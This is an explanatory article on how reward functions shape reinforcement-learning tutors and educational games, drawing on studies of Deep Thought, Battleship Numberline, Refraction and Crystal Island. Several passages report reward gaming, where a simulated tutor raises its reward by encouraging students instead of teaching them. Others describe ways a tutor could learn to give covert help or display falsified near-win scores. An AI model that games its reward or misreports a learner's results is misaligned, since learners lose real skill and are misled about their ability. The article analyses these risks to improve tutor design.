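# Reward design for reinforcement-learning tutors that balance task performance against user wellbeing

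## What a tutor's reward function has to stand for

An intelligent tutoring system is a program that sets a learner exercises, checks the work and offers hints or explanations. Traditionally, it chooses each action by following rules that a teacher or programmer wrote in advance. Reinforcement learning replaces those rules with trial and error. The designers list the actions the tutor can take and write a reward function, which gives a numerical score after each action or session. A learning algorithm then looks for the way of teaching that produces the highest total score.

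The reward therefore has to reflect everything the designers care about. If the tutor is to help people do well without making them miserable, that includes success on today's exercises, lasting skill, and how the learner feels. These can conflict, since learners may gain little from an exercise that goes smoothly and may dislike one that teaches them a lot. A better algorithm doesn't resolve these conflicts, because it only gets closer to maximizing whatever reward the designers specified.

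### One session in the language of reinforcement learning

Undergraduates in a discrete mathematics course at North Carolina State University use Deep Thought, a tutor for logic proofs. *Exploring Induced Pedagogical Strategies Through a Markov Decision Process Framework* (Shen, 2018) describes a version in which the learned part of the tutor makes one kind of decision. Before a new problem, it either shows a worked example, which is an expert's step-by-step solution, or asks the student to solve the problem with hints available.

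The state is what the program has recorded about the student at that moment. Deep Thought's logs provided 133 measurements, including the time spent on a problem, the clicks on the hint button and the number of wrongly applied rules. The researchers kept only a handful, because each added measurement multiplies the number of possible states. The action is the choice between example and problem, the reward is the number that follows, and the policy is the tutor's learned rule for choosing an action in each state. The policy here is simple enough to print on a page: one version used seven two-valued measurements, which give 128 possible states, and had entries for 86 of them. The other 42 never came up in the training data.

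A student who has just seen a worked example arrives at the next problem in a different state from one who has just struggled, so the algorithm has to look beyond the next reward. It maximises the total of the rewards to come, usually with a discount on later ones. Jung, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, in *More, May not the Better*, who trained a policy for a probability tutor at the same university, use the standard definition of this total, the return:

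R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

Here r₁ is the next reward, rₙ is the last one in the session, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. All rewards count equally when γ = 1, but when γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives twenty steps later counts for about 12% as much. The horizon is the period over which future rewards count, and a low γ shortens it in practice even if the formula includes rewards up to the end of the course.

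The algorithm finds a policy by estimating, for each pair of state and action, the return if the tutor takes that action now and the best available ones afterwards. The policy then picks the action with the higher estimate. Shen's estimates came from data on 306 students for whom Deep Thought had chosen between examples and problems at random. When real students are scarce, researchers often train the tutor on a simulated student, a program that imitates a learner. Simpler methods ignore future rewards. A bandit, which has a horizon of one, tries several options, records the reward from each and increasingly chooses those with the highest rewards.

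### Five things the number might measure

Performance is how well the learner does on the task now, with whatever help is available. Learning is a lasting change in what the learner can do later and unaided. Engagement is measured participation, and mood is how the learner feels at a given moment. Wellbeing is how the learner's life goes over weeks or longer, and mood is one noisy sign of it. A tutor can measure some of these much sooner than others.

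| Quantity | Usual measure | When the figure arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Correct answers, hints requested, time per exercise | Within seconds or minutes |
| Learning | A test without help, ideally on new problems | Days to months after practice |
| Engagement | Minutes played, exercises attempted, return visits | At the end of a session; return visits take days |
| Mood | A rating on a short scale, or a sensor such as a camera on the face | At once, for that moment only |
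| Wellbeing | Questionnaires about the recent past | After weeks or months |

An algorithm that learns from thousands of small decisions needs measures that are available quickly, and those are performance, engagement and mood. In the reward, they serve as proxies for things the tutor cannot measure directly. Minutes played may stand in for learning, though players of one maths game stayed longer when it was easier. Mood may stand in for wellbeing, though a student can be frustrated for half an hour in a month that is good overall. Sometimes the policy learns to raise the proxy without achieving the intended goal at all, which researchers call reward hacking. A simulated programming tutor did this by encouraging students instead of teaching them.

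Changes in wellbeing take time to appear and also depend on family, health, money and much else, so a change over a school term is very weak evidence of whether the tutor should have given a particular hint.

### Doing well and learning

The gap between performance and learning is the best documented of these. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, review decades of experiments on motor skills and verbal memory. They define learning as relatively permanent changes in knowledge or behaviour that survive a period of disuse and carry over to new situations, and performance as the temporary fluctuations a teacher can observe during practice or just after it. Either can change without the other. In a classic experiment, rats that wandered a maze for ten days without food appeared to make no progress. Once food appeared at the goal, their errors dropped almost immediately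 to the level of rats that had received food all along. Some practice conditions even move performance and learning in opposite directions, which is a harder problem for anyone writing a reward function.

Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, found such a case with ordinary reading. They had 120 undergraduates study two short passages. Each student then reread one passage and, for the other, wrote down as much as they could remember, without feedback. Different groups took a final recall test after five minutes, two days or a week. Students recalled more of the reread passage after five minutes (81% against 75%), but more of the self-tested passage after two days (68% against 54%) and after a week (56% against 42%).

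The contrast was sharper in a second experiment, with 180 students. One group studied a passage in four periods, and another studied it once and then took three recall tests. The four-period group read the passage about fourteen times, and the tested group read it between three and four times. Five minutes later, the four-period group recalled 83% and the tested group 71%. After a week, the four-period group recalled 40% and the tested group 61%.

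Before the final test the students also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well they expected to remember the passage in a week. The rereaders were the more confident, at 4.8 against 4.0, and went on to remember the least. Yet they also found the passage less interesting, at 3.8 against 4.6. So of two self-reports that a tutor might plausibly collect, confidence favoured the worse method and interest the better one. (The interest question was about the passage, so it says nothing certain about whether students enjoyed testing themselves.)

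A tutor rewarded for scores on the five-minute test would have learned to choose rereading over recall. Adding a confidence rating to the reward would have favored rereading even more.

A similar reversal occurs with mathematics exercises, which are closer to what most tutors teach. Taylor and Rohrer (2010), in *The Effect of Interleaving Practice*, gave children four kinds of problem, either in blocks of one kind or mixed together. Mixing lowered the children's scores during practice but doubled them on a test a day later. The children's errors suggest that mixing helped because it made them better at choosing the right procedure for each problem, which they don't have to do when every problem in a block is of the same kind.

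Help can have the same effect. Soderstrom and Bjork describe an experiment in which some people learned to track a target with a joystick while someone physically guided their movements. They did better than an unguided group during training and on the first short-term tests, but worse six weeks later. Hints in a logic proof differ from physical guidance, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Such findings also don't justify rewarding mistakes. Mixed practice produces errors along with learning, but exercises that are far too hard produce errors too.

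### A reward at every step or one at the end

A score on a later test is the obvious reward for a tutor meant to improve learning, but it comes only once. Students in Deep Thought's training data worked through an average of 23.7 problems over 5.29 hours, and it is hard to tell from a single exam mark at the end which of the tutor's choices helped. This is the credit assignment problem, and it gets worse as the delay grows. A reward after each decision makes credit easy to assign, but it requires a quantity that is meaningful at each step. Time saved is a risky choice. Shen describes RLATES, a database design tutor whose reward was based on the time students took. Its students finished significantly faster than those on a comparison system, but their exam results showed no significant difference in knowledge. That result is disappointing if time was meant to stand for learning, though it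 would be a success if the aim was to save time.

Deep Thought gave researchers a way to compare frequent and final rewards. Its problems come in six levels. The first serves as a pre-test, and the last problem of each level is one the student must solve without the tutor's help. Exam scores were not available for the students in the training data, so the reward used scores on these last problems, which resemble the exam, on a scale from 0 to 100. Shen defined two versions:

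- immediate reward = score on this level − score on the previous level
- delayed reward = score on level 6 − score on level 1

A student who quit brought a reward of −300 on the last problem attempted.

For a student who finishes, the two versions add up to exactly the same total, because the intermediate scores cancel: (L₂ − L₁) + (L₃ − L₂) + … + (L₆ − L₅) = L₆ − L₁. What separates them is timing. With discounting, a gain on level 2 counts almost in full under the immediate reward, while under the delayed one the tutor's early choices see only a heavily shrunken number from far away. That difference was enough to produce nearly opposite policies. The one trained on immediate rewards had 65 entries for worked examples and 21 for problems; the one trained on the delayed reward had 18 for examples and 48 for problems. (They also relied on different measurements of the student, so timing may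 not explain all of it.)

In autumn 2016, the researchers randomly assigned 106 students to one of the two policies or to a tutor that chose at random, and 94 finished. Shen's 2019 dissertation, *Improving Learning & Reducing Time*, reports the scores on the later classroom exam. "Slower" and "faster" refer to the students' response times on the first level.

| Mean exam score | Immediate reward | Delayed reward | Random choice |
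|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 87.5 | 86.5 | 77.0 |
| Slower students | 91.0 | 81.3 | 62.2 |
| Faster students | 83.3 | 92.4 | 88.8 |

Across all students, the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Among slower students, the immediate-reward policy did significantly better than random choice (p = 0.01) and the delayed-reward policy did not (p = 0.21), so Shen concludes that immediate rewards work better. But the direct comparison between the two policies was far from significant (p = 0.75). The researchers also split students into slower and faster groups after the fact, with only 12 to 18 slower students under each policy, and in an earlier trial of the same tutor the faster half seemed to benefit. This looks like fair evidence that a tutor can learn something useful from frequent rewards, but the trial leaves open whether it learns more from them than from a single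 final reward.

The penalty for quitting had no visible effect either. Between 87% and 90% of students finished under each of the three conditions, including random choice. Deep Thought was a course assignment, so students already had reasons to finish, and no policy could add much to them.

There is a way to keep the final test as the source of the reward and still have a number at every step. Jung and colleagues started from normalized learning gain, the improvement from pre-test to post-test divided by the improvement that was possible:

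normalized learning gain = (post-test − pre-test) / (1 − pre-test)

with scores between 0 and 1. They then used a neural network to spread this final figure over the individual steps of each student's session, as inferred rewards. Trained on the records of 635 students, the resulting policy significantly outperformed one that experts had designed, though the experiment did not test how much of this came from the inferred rewards.

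The formula gives a larger reward for the same improvement when a student starts from a higher score. A rise from 0.2 to 0.4 earns 0.25, while a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 earns 0.5. Near the top of the scale, small changes have large effects. A slip from 0.9 to 0.8 scores −1, which is as large as the +1 for a perfect finish. If the post-test comes straight after practice, the whole calculation still depends on performance, however carefully the network distributes the reward.

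### Putting several objectives into one reward

Suppose the designers have chosen two measures, L for learning and M for mood, each summed over the horizon. They can combine these in three basic ways.

- A weighted sum multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds the results: maximise w₁L + w₂M.
- A constraint is a condition the policy must meet whatever reward it would gain by breaking it: maximise L subject to M ≥ m, where m is the lowest acceptable level.
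- Strict priority ranks the objectives and lets the lower one decide only between policies that tie on the higher: maximise M among the policies for which L = Lₘₐₓ.

Deep Thought's penalty for quitting makes its reward a weighted sum. Level scores run from 0 to 100, so one student's departure cancels three times the largest gain another student could make. A designer who picks the penalty is deciding how large a gain in scores would make up for one student quitting, whether or not anyone thinks of it that way.

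In an invented example, a learner working alone has a 0.5 chance of solving each exercise in a set. The tutor can help with the first exercise, which raises the chance of success to 0.9 but leaves the learner's skill unchanged. Or it can set the first exercise as a challenge, without help. The chance of success then stays at 0.5, but the effort raises the learner's chance on every later exercise to 0.55. The learner does all the later exercises alone, and the reward is 1 for each exercise solved.

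With a horizon of one exercise, help earns 0.9 and the challenge 0.5, so the tutor helps. With a horizon of twenty, the expected totals are:

- help: 0.9 + 19 × 0.50 = 10.40
- challenge: 0.5 + 19 × 0.55 = 10.95

Now the challenge is better. The two options tie at nine exercises, and from ten onwards the small gain in skill outweighs the early loss. Discounting can reverse this even if the horizon stays the same. At γ = 0.9, help still has the higher return over twenty exercises, 4.79 against 4.78, and the challenge does not become better until the twenty-second.

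The choice also depends on how the reward treats mood. Suppose the learner's mood, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.8 after help and 0.5 after the challenge, with no difference later on. Over twenty undiscounted exercises, the challenge loses 0.4 solved exercises on the first and gains 0.95 on the rest, a net gain of 0.55 before counting mood. If a weighted sum counts each point of mood as half a solved exercise, the challenge loses another 0.15 and still wins. If a point of mood is worth two solved exercises, the challenge loses another 0.6, and help wins. A constraint that mood must never fall below 0.6 rules out the challenge at any horizon, however much the learner would gain from it. If solved exercises take strict priority, the challenge wins over twenty exercises regardless of mood. Mood would matter only at a horizon of exactly nine, where the options tie on solved exercises.

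Both plans above assumed that the tutor could help only once. If it can help on every exercise, doing so earns 20 × 0.9 = 18, far more than either plan, and the learner finishes with the same skill as at the start. A longer horizon makes this worse by adding more assisted successes to the total. The reward has to come from exercises the learner does alone, as in Deep Thought, where the tutor gave no help on the last problem of each level.

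## A maths game tuned for longer play: Battleship Numberline

Minutes played are about the easiest reward to collect, because a game's server can log them without asking the player anything. They are also a plausible proxy for learning, since a child who stops playing a maths game learns nothing more from it. Battleship Numberline, an online game about estimating numbers, is a good test of that proxy. A group at Carnegie Mellon University varied the game's design across about 80,000 play sessions and recorded how long people played and, for a small subset, how quickly they improved.

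The player tries to hit a target on a number line, for example from 0 to 100. In one version the target is a visible ship, and the player types the number that matches its position. In the other, the target is a hidden submarine, and the player sees a number and clicks where it belongs on the line. A bomb falls on the chosen spot. A hit sets off an explosion and earns a gold star, while a miss brings a splash and corrective feedback. Nobody wins or loses, and players can leave whenever they like.

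The width of the target sets the difficulty. If a submarine is at 20 and the player clicks on 29, the bomb hits a target 20 units wide but misses one 10 units wide. The designers can therefore make the game much easier without changing the numbers the player has to place.

### Easier targets kept people playing

According to game design guides and several psychological theories, people are most engaged when a task is neither too hard nor too easy. Researchers call this the inverted-U hypothesis because a graph of engagement against difficulty would rise to a peak and then fall. Lomas, Patel and colleagues (2013), in *Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments*, set out to find the level of difficulty at which engagement peaks.

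They ran their first experiment on BrainPop, a website popular with teachers of grades 4 to 8, between December 2011 and March 2012. It covered 10,478 sessions of whole-number estimation. The game randomly gave each session a ship or a submarine and one of three target widths, with these average results:

| Target width, as a share of the line | Hit rate | Estimates per session | Seconds per session | Accuracy of estimates |
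|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 29% | 12.6 | 60.9 | 78.8% |
| 10% | 43% | 14.6 | 66.5 | 79.5% |
| 20% | 63% | 17.0 | 71.6 | 79.6% |

With the widest targets, players made about a third more estimates than with the narrowest and spent 18% more time on them. The differences in accuracy were not significant, so players did not become careless. Across the six combinations of target width and type, engagement rose in a straight line as the game got easier, with no sign of a peak.

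The number of estimates players make and the seconds they spend playing are both reasonable measures of engagement, and they agree for target width but not for target type. Players made more estimates with submarines (17.0 against 12.2) but spent longer with ships (73.3 seconds against 60.3), because typing a number takes longer than clicking on a line. Lomas and colleagues therefore multiplied the two measures and took the logarithm. This gives the logarithm of each measure equal weight, since log(estimates × seconds) = log(estimates) + log(seconds). By that combined measure, ships and submarines did not differ significantly (p = 0.57).

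Players missed even the widest targets in this experiment more than a third of the time, so the peak might have been further towards the easy end. The second experiment, in spring 2012, included much easier settings. It covered 69,642 sessions, with target widths from 4% to 40% of the line and time limits from 2 to 30 seconds (five seconds longer for ships). The researchers also varied the set of numbers and their order, and used a four-question pre-test to divide players into higher and lower ability. This made 28,800 possible combinations, with fewer than three sessions each on average, so the analysis estimated the effects of single factors and pairs of factors instead of comparing complete designs.

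Engagement kept rising with target size, although the researchers had expected the largest targets to be trivially easy and to put players off. Longer time limits also increased both success and engagement, and the shortest limits drove players away more than any other design feature. When Lomas and colleagues plotted engagement against the predicted hit rate, the curve bent slightly but never turned down. They had too little data on hit rates above 90% to rule out a peak there, but a game with that hit rate would be very easy by the standards of earlier theories, some of which put the best success rate at 50% or lower.

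How long people played depended on more than their success. When the game repeated a missed number on the next turn, players hit more targets but hardly played any longer. A mixed set of 45 fractions held higher-ability players' attention better than an easier set of 15, and better than a set of six familiar fractions with about the same hit rate. Lomas and colleagues suspect that variety explains this. If so, a designer could lengthen play by adding new material while keeping the targets small.

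### When people do seek a challenge

The results differ from those of a study of online chess by Abuhamdeh and Csikszentmihalyi, which Lomas and colleagues discuss. Chess players reported the most enjoyment against stronger opponents, whom they had about a 20% chance of beating. They chose their opponents, knew the opponents' ratings in advance and could raise their own rating by winning, but Battleship Numberline players got a random difficulty, did not know what it was and gained no status from coping with it. The chess study also measured enjoyment with a survey, whereas the game recorded only how long people played.

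*Is difficulty overrated?* (2017), a follow-up, tested the role of choice. In 10,472 sessions of an online educational game, some players chose their own difficulty and others were assigned one blindly. Moderate difficulty was the most motivating for players who chose it, while the easiest games were the most motivating for players who had no choice. People who pick a moderate level may differ from those who pick an easy one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing. Still, it suggests that whether the inverted U appears can depend on who sets the difficulty. In two further experiments, moderate novelty worked better than high or low novelty, and close games were more motivating.

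This matters for a tutor because it normally sets the difficulty itself. If its reward is playing time, the experiments suggest that it will learn to make the exercises easier. (Some designers avoid this by rewarding a suitable level of difficulty directly.)

### Does longer play make up for slower learning?

Lomas and colleagues examined how easier targets affected learning in 1,392 players who had each made more than 30 estimates with decimals, presented in random order. They measured the distance between each estimate and the correct position, as a share of the line, and tracked how this error shrank over the first 30 attempts. The error doesn't depend on whether the bomb hit, so a larger target doesn't make a player look more accurate. Players with larger targets improved more slowly (p = 0.02).

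That is a worrying result, but it comes from only 2% of the sessions. It excludes anyone who left before the thirty-first estimate, and people willing to make thirty attempts at tiny targets may be unusually keen. This could make small targets look better for learning than they are. The researchers checked whether differences in ability could explain the result. Lower-ability players improved faster, so having more of them in the groups with smaller targets could have produced it, but their share differed by only two percentage points. The researchers didn't measure interest or patience, so they couldn't rule out differences in those. Lomas and colleagues also concede that aiming at large and small targets may involve different kinds of learning.

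This measure also may not reflect lasting skill. The players improved within a single session, and the experiments that Soderstrom and Bjork reviewed show that improvement during practice can be a poor predictor of what people retain. BrainPop's players were anonymous and the researchers did not follow them over time, so they could not test them later. One child could also account for several sessions by quitting and starting again, possibly with a different design. Lomas and colleagues argue that this improves their measure of preference, because leaving one version for another expresses a preference, but it does not improve the measurement of learning.

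Suppose, though, that the difference in learning is real. A defender of playing time could reply that slower learning doesn't matter if people practise for longer. The published averages allow a rough test. Lomas and colleagues modelled improvement against the logarithm of the number of attempts, which means that early attempts help more than later ones:

error after n attempts = a − b ln n

Here a is the error on the first attempt and b is the rate of learning. The improvement since the first attempt is b ln n. In the first experiment, players made 12.6 estimates with the narrowest targets and 17.0 with the widest. Since ln 12.6 = 2.53 and ln 17.0 = 2.83, a third more attempts would bring only about 12% more improvement at the same rate of learning. If wide targets slowed learning by more than about 11%, players would improve less with them despite the extra play. If every attempt produced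 the same improvement, that threshold would be 26%.

This calculation applies a learning curve from keen players of the decimal game to average players of the whole-number game, so it doesn't show which design taught more. The p-value of 0.02 doesn't measure the size of the slowdown. But the calculation does show that the defence holds only if the slowdown is small, and that the defence weakens as practice brings diminishing returns.

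The widest targets also added only about eleven seconds to an average session of one minute, while earlier classroom experiments had found improvements in accuracy after 20 minutes of play. Most play took place during school hours, when a child who spends longer on one exercise may spend less on another, so a teacher would care about learning per minute as well as total learning.

Easy targets may teach less partly because players miss less often, and the game gives corrective feedback after a miss. Multiplying the average number of estimates by the average miss rate gives roughly nine misses per session with the narrowest targets and six with the widest. If that is about right, players with wide targets received fewer corrections even though they practised for longer. Lomas and colleagues did not test this explanation, but a designer could test it by showing the exact error after every attempt.

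A better experiment would randomly assign identifiable students to small or large targets and let them play for as long as they liked. A week or more later, every student, including those who had quit after two attempts, would take the same estimation test without targets. Each group's average score would reflect both the slower learning and the longer play. Giving a third and a fourth group a fixed amount of practice would show how much of any difference came from time alone.

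### Letting a bandit choose the design

The 2013 experiments assigned players to designs at random, so many people spent their session with a version that already seemed unpopular from the data. A bandit avoids much of this by assigning more players to the more popular designs as results come in, while still trying the others often enough to correct for early results that were poor by chance.

In *Interface design optimization as a multi-armed bandit problem*, Lomas, Forlizzi and colleagues (2016) ran two experiments that compared bandit algorithms with random assignment, using engagement to choose the game's design. The bandits rapidly explored the possible designs and automatically settled on the best one, while assigning fewer players to poor versions. But the researchers concluded that people were essential to make sure such systems optimise the right metric, and they proposed ways to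 keep designers' judgement involved.

Based on the 2013 data, a bandit rewarded for the number of estimates would choose submarines, and one rewarded for seconds played would choose ships. Both would choose wide targets. The researchers thought the ship covering 40% of the line was too easy, but that judgment won't affect a bandit's choices unless someone builds it into the reward or removes the design from the list. The bandit would be maximizing its reward as intended, so a faster algorithm would only settle on the wide ship sooner.

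A bandit can also make the mistake harder to notice. Lomas and colleagues could compare learning under large and small targets because random assignment had put many players in both groups. A bandit that favours large targets assigns few players to small ones, leaving less evidence about the design that may teach better. Assigning a fixed share of players at random would preserve the comparison but reduce engagement somewhat.

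Bandit assignment also causes statistical problems. *Statistical Consequences of using Multiarmed Bandits to Conduct Adaptive Educational Experiments* (2019), a simulation study, found that it produces more false positives than a conventional experiment, especially when the mix of students changes over time. This is a concern for a game on BrainPop, where traffic ranged from 200 sessions a day in school holidays to 10,000 when the site featured the game. If keener players arrive just as the bandit is favouring one design, their enthusiasm makes that design look better than it is.

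Bandit algorithms don't have to be used to maximise playing time. Schmucker (2025) used them to choose which help students received with particular questions and evaluated the resulting policies in 166,000 practice sessions, where student outcomes improved significantly. Tailoring the help to individual students seemed unlikely to add much, because its effects often differed too little from one student to another. Designers with limited time may gain more from developing a good measure of outcomes than from building an elaborate policy.

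### Help that players don't notice

A ship that covers almost half the line is obviously easy to hit, so players may give themselves little credit when they do. Lomas and colleagues predicted that people would play longer if they could attribute their success to their own competence. They suggested achieving this honestly, with a tutorial or more informative feedback. A game could also do it by secretly helping players.

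Khajah, Roads and colleagues, in *Designing Engaging Games Using Bayesian Optimization*, paid people to try a game for several minutes, after which they could leave or carry on without further pay. The researchers measured how long people continued and also asked them to predict how long others would play. To find better designs, the researchers used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts the engagement of untried designs and uses those predictions to choose what to test next. They found that covertly assisting the player in a simple two-dimensional game could make people persist for longer.

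Hidden help may be harmless in entertainment. In a tutor, it would raise both performance and engagement, so a reward that counted both would credit it twice, even if the learner gained no skill. Visible help can do this too, as in the joystick experiment. But hidden help also gives students a false impression of their ability, which could lead them to stop practising too early or pick work that is too hard.

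A related study shows how easily rewarding engagement can alter the feedback students receive. In *Boosting Engagement With Educational Software Using Near Wins*, Khajah, Mozer and colleagues worked with Woot Math, an online fractions tutor that awards up to three stars per lesson. They explicitly used engagement as a proxy for learning, assuming that more engagement leads to more learning, and measured it by whether students repeated a lesson. For randomly chosen results, the software raised the displayed score to just short of the next star, but never changed the number of stars.

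Across the full dataset, the lowest-scoring students were more likely to repeat a lesson after a near win. But the near wins the researchers created at random had no reliable effect. Students who come close to a star on their own probably differ from those who don't, at least in skill, and random assignment removes such differences. A tutor trained on the raw records could easily have learned to stage near wins, even though they don't reliably lead students to repeat a lesson.

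Khajah and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a future system could adjust the displayed score according to a model of the student's engagement. If the model predicted that a near win would not bring the student back, the system might show a lower score. If such a system were rewarded for repeated lessons, the reward would not favour true scores over false ones. The simplest remedy is to keep the tutor from choosing the displayed score, so that it cannot learn to show a false one, whatever its reward.

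### Refraction: a reward for getting through the material

Refraction, a fractions game from the University of Washington, also rewarded persistence, but measured it by progress. Players split laser beams to send the right fraction of power to each spaceship. More than 500,000 people had played it, and many left early, especially on children's websites. Mandel, Liu and colleagues trained a policy to choose the order of the game's early material in *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (2014).

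That material consisted of seven concepts, such as halves, ninths and spatial reasoning, each with two to four levels. The policy chose six of them, one at a time, and could not repeat a concept or skip a necessary tutorial. It received a reward of 1 for each concept the player completed after the first, though the last one counted only if the player also passed a final test level. Mandel and colleagues did not reward learning directly because players could quit at any time, which made it impractical to test them as they left. They argued that finishing a concept takes some mastery, but acknowledged that players could get through most levels by trial and error, and gave this as one reason for not rewarding the first concept.

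The researchers first collected data from about 11,300 players who received the concepts in random order. They then estimated how a new policy would perform, without testing it on anyone, by weighting the results of players whose random sequence happened to match the policy's choices. The reward had no discount, but they trained the policy with a discount factor of γ = 0.5 because they had too little data to predict reliably further ahead.

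They then tested the adaptive policy on 2,000 new players, 500 in each of four groups. It earned 32% more reward than either random order or the game designers' sequence (p = 0.002 and p < 0.0001). The absolute gain was 0.38 concepts, or about one extra level per player. The designers' sequence did no better than random order, although the designers had tested it extensively. The best fixed sequence the researchers found was not significantly better than random either, so adapting to the player seems to have mattered. As far as Mandel and colleagues could tell, the policy gave the concept of halves to players who did well in the introduction, and spatial puzzles with no mathematics to those who struggled.

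This reward is harder to exploit than playing time. The policy could not enlarge a target, extend a time limit or solve a level for the player, so it could only increase its reward by getting people through levels the designers had written. It could still leave out one concept altogether, and the best fixed sequence left out fourths. Struggling players may also have stayed longer partly because the mathematics came later. A fractions test for all 2,000 players, including those who quit, would have shown whether the extra level taught them anything.

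## A science game that scored learning and engagement separately: Crystal Island

Researchers had little chance to test the players of Battleship Numberline and Refraction. Students play Crystal Island, a science game from North Carolina State University, at school, where researchers can give all of them a test and a questionnaire. This allows separate rewards for learning and engagement. In *Balancing Learning and Engagement in Game-Based Learning Environments with Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Sawyer, Rowe and Lester (2017) trained a planner that kept these rewards separate. The training produced a set of policies, each suited to a different view of how much learning a gain in engagement is worth.

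### The game and its planner

*Integrating Learning, Problem Solving, and Engagement in Narrative-Centered Learning Environments* (Rowe, Shores and colleagues, 2011) describes a version of Crystal Island in which the student arrives on a remote island where an illness is spreading through a research team. The student questions patients and the camp cook, reads books and posters about microbes, and tests food in the laboratory. Tests are limited, and a student who wastes them has to earn more by answering microbiology questions. The source of the illness is contaminated milk, and the student solves the mystery by bringing the camp nurse the right diagnosis and treatment.

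A planner adjusts the story while the student plays. *Optimizing Player Experience in Interactive Narrative Planning* (Rowe, Mott and Lester, 2014) describes an earlier planner for Crystal Island, built around thirteen kinds of event that can unfold in several ways without spoiling the plot. For example, when the student asks a patient called Teresa about her symptoms, the planner decides how much she reveals. After a useful conversation, it decides whether to remind the student to write down the findings. It also makes decisions about hints, the student's abilities in the game and which disease is behind the outbreak.

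To collect training data, the researchers had 453 students at two middle schools play for up to 55 minutes while the game made all these decisions at random. The 402 usable records contained 10,057 decisions, or about 25 per student. Rowe and colleagues then trained separate planners on three different rewards, each of which arrived only at the end of the game:

- Learning: +100 if the student's normalized learning gain was at or above the median, and −100 if it was below.
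- Presence: the same rule, applied to a questionnaire about how far the student felt transported into the game's world.
- Solving the mystery: +100 for success, which about 31% of students achieved, and −100 for failure.

Presence is a broader idea of engagement than minutes played because it concerns what the experience was like. But the scoring is crude. A student just below the median counts as −100 and one just above it as +100, while a large gain scores no higher than a moderate one.

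### Do the two rewards conflict?

Keeping two rewards separate is worthwhile only if they sometimes favour different choices. In the 2011 study, 153 eighth-graders played the game, and the more engaged students also learned more, even after Rowe and colleagues controlled for background knowledge and experience with games. They took this as evidence against the view that engagement in games reduces learning. But the finding compares different students. A keen student may learn more and feel more absorbed whatever the planner does, and a particular reminder could still help that student learn while making the game less fun.

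The planners from 2014 offer more direct evidence. Rowe and colleagues compared the policy trained on learning with those trained on the other rewards, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from only 0.22 to 0.35. Changing the discount factor made far less difference. Policies trained on learning with factors of 0.1 and 0.9 had a kappa of 0.94, probably because there was no earlier reward to weigh against the one at the end.

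Weak agreement doesn't prove a conflict, however. If two options have nearly the same effect on learning, the learning policy's choice between them is nearly arbitrary, and the presence policy can choose the other with little loss of learning. The planner may also have had little power over presence. The policy trained on presence had an expected reward of 68.4, against 56.2 for random choices, but the difference was not statistically significant. For learning, the figures were 25.4 and 3.6, a significant difference (p < 0.001). In the 2011 study, experienced game players had also reported more presence than others, so the presence score depends partly on who is playing. If the planner can hardly change presence, giving up learning would gain little engagement.

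### Four policies, two scores

Suppose, though, that learning and engagement do conflict, and that a planner can choose among four policies. The table below gives invented average scores for learning and engagement under each policy, on scales from 0 to 100. The last three columns give the weighted sum w × learning + (1 − w) × engagement for three values of w, the weight on learning.

| Policy | Learning | Engagement | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
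|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: frequent quizzes | 80 | 30 | 40 | 55 | 70 |
| B: free exploration | 30 | 80 | 70 | 55 | 40 |
| C: some of each | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| D: constant reminders | 45 | 40 | 41 | 42.5 | 44 |

Policy C dominates policy D because D is worse on both scores. No policy dominates A, B or C, because switching from any of them to another policy lowers at least one score. These three form the Pareto front, which *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines as the set of policies that no other policy dominates.

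The weighted sum is 30 + 50w for A and 80 − 50w for B. B scores higher when w is below 0.5, A scores higher when w is above 0.5, and they tie at 55 when w = 0.5. The better of the two therefore always scores at least 55. C always scores 50, so no weight selects it, although it is the only policy that reaches 50 on both measures and probably the one many people would call balanced.

On a graph of learning against engagement, C lies below the straight line from A to B. A weighted sum can only select policies on the outer edge of the plotted points, called the convex hull. C is on the Pareto front but inside the hull, so a weighted sum can't select it. *gTLO* (2022), a paper on an alternative method, describes the same limit on linear weights.

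Other rules can select C. Multiplying the two scores gives C 2,500, against 2,400 for A or B, and requiring at least 40 on each score would also select C. But the weighted sum is easier for ordinary algorithms to handle, because the planner can weight each reward as it arrives and add up the results. The product of two totals can't be divided among the steps in that way.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), a theoretical paper, cites a proof that varying the weights can find every Pareto-optimal policy. The proof is compatible with this example if the planner may choose at random. Tossing a coin between A and B at the start of each game gives averages of 55 and 55, which beat C on both scores. If such mixtures count as policies, C is no longer on the front. But no individual student gets 55 and 55, because half get a dull game and the other half learn little. A teacher who wanted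 C for every student wouldn't regard the coin toss as an improvement. Setting w = 0.5 doesn't ensure an even split, since A, B and every mixture of the two earn the same weighted reward, 55.

### Convex Hull Value Iteration

Sawyer and colleagues used Convex Hull Value Iteration, which finds, in a single run, every policy that is best for some weighting. Training a separate planner for w = 0.1, w = 0.2 and so on might miss a policy that is best only within a narrow range of w. The method comes from *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008).

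Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each pair of state and action, the estimated return Q, and improves it by repeated use of this rule:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is an action available there, and E is the average over what might happen. The maximum keeps only the best next action. With two rewards and no weights, there may be no single best action, so the new method stores a set of vectors instead. Each vector is a pair of numbers, such as [80, 30] for learning and engagement. An update goes as follows:

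1. Gather the vectors of all the actions available in the next state.
2. Discard every vector that is not the best for any weights.
3. Multiply the remaining vectors by γ and add the immediate reward, which is also a vector.
4. If several next states are possible, combine their sets according to the probability of each state, and discard again.

In symbols, the maximum gives way to the hull of all the sets together:

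Q(s, a) = E[r + γ hull ⋃ Q(s′, a′)]

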